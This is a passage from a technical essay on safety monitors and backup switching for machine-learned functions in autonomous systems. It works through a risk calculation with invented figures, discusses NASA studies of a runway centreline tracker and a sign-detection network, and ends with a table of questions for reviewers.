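All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the learned function behaves unsafely once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 case in 100. Missed failures then cause harm once in 100,000 hours. The monitor makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, so false alarms cause 0.36 unnecessary switches an hour. If one switch in 10,000 does harm, these unnecessary switches cause harm 3.6 times in 100,000 hours.

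The total is 4.6 in 100,000 per hour, compared with 100 in 100,000 without a monitor, so the monitor is well worth having. But more than three quarters of the remaining harm comes from unnecessary switches.

Engineers can usually make a monitor more sensitive by accepting more false alarms. Suppose halving the missed failures doubles the false alarms, and vice versa.

| Monitor setting | Failures missed | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Harm from missed failures, per 100,000 hours | Harm from switching, per 100,000 hours | Total |
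|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 2% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Original | 1% | 1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| More sensitive | 0.5% | 2 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

The more sensitive monitor catches more failures but makes the system less safe. Even a monitor that caught every failure would lower the risk of harm by only 1 in 100,000 per hour, and an extra 0.1 switches an hour would cancel that out. A better backup would help more here. If it halved the chance that a switch does harm, the total risk with the original monitor would fall to 2.8 in 100,000 per hour.

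The sum uses the same h for every switch, although a switch after a genuine alarm is probably more dangerous because the vehicle is already in trouble. These switches happen only about 0.001 times an hour. They would hardly matter if one in 10,000 ended in harm, but if one in ten did, they would add 9.9 in 100,000 per hour, more than twice the original total. Engineers should therefore estimate h separately for genuine and false alarms.

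False alarms often come in bursts, so 30 of them during three seconds of glare may cause one switch or many, depending on the condition for returning to the learned function. Engineers have to measure the monitor's miss rate in situations where the learned function actually fails, because a monitor that uses the same camera may have trouble with the same images. To support a figure of one harmful switch in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 30,000 independent forced switches without harm. So many tests are realistic only in simulation, and they have to be spread across the operating domain in the same proportions as false alarms in service.

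Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, provide a more rigorous precedent for adding the two kinds of harm. They analyse a conventionally engineered channel paired with one so simple that its designers can plausibly claim it is perfect. They consider both faults of omission (failing to act when needed) and faults of commission (acting unnecessarily), and combine the two for monitored systems of a kind proposed for aircraft.

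Other researchers have developed measures that allow for a harmful monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines *safety gain* as the system's safety with its monitor minus its safety without it. The value ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the monitor did more harm than good. The paper also defines measures for the remaining hazard and the loss of availability. Brat and Pai similarly recommend weighing what is lost when an intervention fails against what is gained when one succeeds.

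Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues give the most direct evidence that good detection isn't enough, although they count time and resets instead of accidents. If every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task, even an ideal detector that spots each failure immediately is worse than no detector once it raises false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. Conventional measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but when the team counted time and resets, acting on the alarms was worse than never intervening in all 15 comparisons.

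### A learned runway-centreline tracker

A NASA study of an uncrewed aircraft shows how test results can become switching rules. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines a network that helps keep the aircraft on the runway centreline as it taxis. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple conventional controller then steers.

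He and Schumann tested the system in the X-Plane flight simulator. Each run down the runway took about three minutes, so they couldn't try every combination of conditions. Their analysis tool, SYSAI, builds a statistical model from the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one, concentrating on conditions near the suspected edge of safe behaviour. The same method would be a sensible way to choose dense tests around a switching boundary. At three minutes each, the 30,000 forced switches in the invented example would take about 62 days on one simulator.

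One analysis mapped the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stayed within 40 ft of the centreline. Another varied the time of day. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m., and its success rate was satisfactory in the morning, better around noon and worse after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway. He and Schumann therefore set a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. A reviewer should ask why the rule allows another half hour after performance starts to drop. The time of day also predicts the shadow only roughly, because the shadow depends on the season and the runway's direction too.

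The design includes a second network for the same job, which is less accurate overall but also less sensitive to dirt on the lens. The first network fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens, so the monitor then switches to the second. If neither network is good enough, the monitor switches to a conventional backup.

Switching between networks makes the system available more often, but it also relies on the monitor to establish that an unassured network is safe to use. Some rules select a network based on the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which is itself a network's output. If the active network's output places the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, the monitor may keep the wrong network in control. The monitor can also use satellite navigation, but He and Schumann don't treat those measurements as verified.

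He and Schumann require that the switch not cause large transients or alternate between components. The design allows a gradual handover to limit transients. An earlier version of the study, from 2023, gives an example of a rule to limit repeated switching. The monitor may switch to the second network only if that network has been inactive for 20 seconds and the image has been poor for 10. This is reasonable when the aim is better performance, but a 10-second wait could be much too long in an emergency. The 2024 version also limits how often control may pass between a network and the backup. Unless that limit applies only to returns to the network, it could block a handover to the backup that the aircraft needs.

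Reviewers should also compare formulas with their descriptions, because the two disagree in one of the 2024 rules. The formula restricts the second network when the aircraft is left of the centreline and drifting right. In the description, the first network is active and the system is supposed to switch to that same network, so either the formula or the description must be wrong.

The study shows how to find where each network works and express the result as rules a monitor can check, but it doesn't test the switch. He and Schumann report no runs in which control switches partway down the runway, and they leave harmful transients to future work. They also don't specify the conventional backup, so nobody can calculate from the study where it could recover.

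*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) goes further with a similar centreline tracker by comparing a probabilistic model of the whole system with and without a runtime guard. If the guard rejects a set number of outputs in a row, the aircraft aborts the taxi. The analysis calculates the probabilities of an abort and of unsafe behaviour, both of which go into the risk sum.

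### From a safety target to a network's error rate

The figure for unsafe behaviour in the risk sum must come from a more reliable source than an invented example. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts with an aviation safety target and derives the error rate a network is allowed, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign.

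The target for failing to warn is one in 1,000 per flight hour, because the pilots should see the sign anyway and the safety assessment rates the failure as minor. After the assessment divides this target among the parts of the system and allows for two signs per flight, the learned part may miss a sign at most 2 times in 10,000 taxi operations.

The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if it appears in at least 6 of them. A miss therefore takes at least 7 failed images. If p is the chance of failure on each image and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

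Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This meets the target if p is at most about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which gives a chance of about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. Pai then calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent samples to measure the error rate to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measurement is off by more than that.

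The images aren't independent, as Pai acknowledges. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the pilots need about 66 m to react and stop. The system must detect the sign from 85 m away, which leaves about 1.2 s for all 12 images. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the rest. In the extreme case where the network recognises a sign in every image or in none, an error rate of 0.1 means it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

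Pai defends the calculation as a way to set requirements, which it can't verify. Verification has to use realistic sequences of images, and the system must also meet the overall target. Showing only that the network meets the 0.1 limit would establish little about missed signs. To support the overall target directly with 95 per cent confidence, a team would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a miss.

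The study does not directly address switching. It covers a single channel with no backup, and it leaves out the system's automatic brakes and false detections. Pai says that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. With automatic brakes, a false detection would be equivalent to an unnecessary switch.

This omission matters because a design change that reduces missed signs can look like an improvement even if it causes many more false confirmations. If the system confirmed a sign after 5 detections instead of 6, the calculated chance of missing one would fall by a factor of about 15. But if the network also detects a sign in 1 in 20 images that have none, the chance of a false confirmation in each set of 12 images would rise by a factor of about 17, and there are many more stretches of taxiway without signs than with them.

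### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can't repeat the whole test programme, but can ask for the document or result that settles each point. Several of the questions below follow Brat and Pai's recommendations. For example, they recommend verifying that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it, and checking the operating domains assumed for the monitor and the backup against the real one.

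| Question | Document or test that answers it |
|---|---|
| Where do the backup and the learned function differ most, in value and in timing? | The record of differences for each region of the operating domain |
| From which states can the backup recover, with every delay included? | The calculation of the recoverable region, and the dense boundary tests with a worst-case stand-in |
| Where did each threshold come from, and how rigorous was that work? | The trace from the monitor's requirements to the analysis or test data behind them |
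| What happens if a false alarm comes at the worst moment? | The forced-switch results, with a map of the conditions they covered |
| How much extra delay or stale data can the handover tolerate? | The delay tests, compared with the timing budget |
| How large is the transient, and who or what does it affect? | Recordings from switches during demanding manoeuvres, compared with the legal or design limit |
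| Can any rule against repeated switching delay the backup? | The switching logic, and the test of a failure just after a return |
| Can one fault or condition disable the learned function together with the monitor or the backup? | The common-cause analysis, including shared sensors and power supplies |
| Do the assumed operating domains match the real one? | The domain descriptions for the monitor and the backup, compared with operating records |
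| How much harm comes from missed failures, and how much from switching? | The risk sum, with a source for each number |
| Has anyone changed the network, backup or monitor since the tests? | The configuration record, and the repeated boundary tests |

Brat and Pai also recommend recording the monitor's data in service. For the switch, the record should include the time and cause of each handover, the state of the vehicle and both functions' outputs. If the specification allows 0.36 unnecessary switches an hour and the fleet averages two, the estimate of harm from switching is more than five times too low, even if no accident has happened yet.
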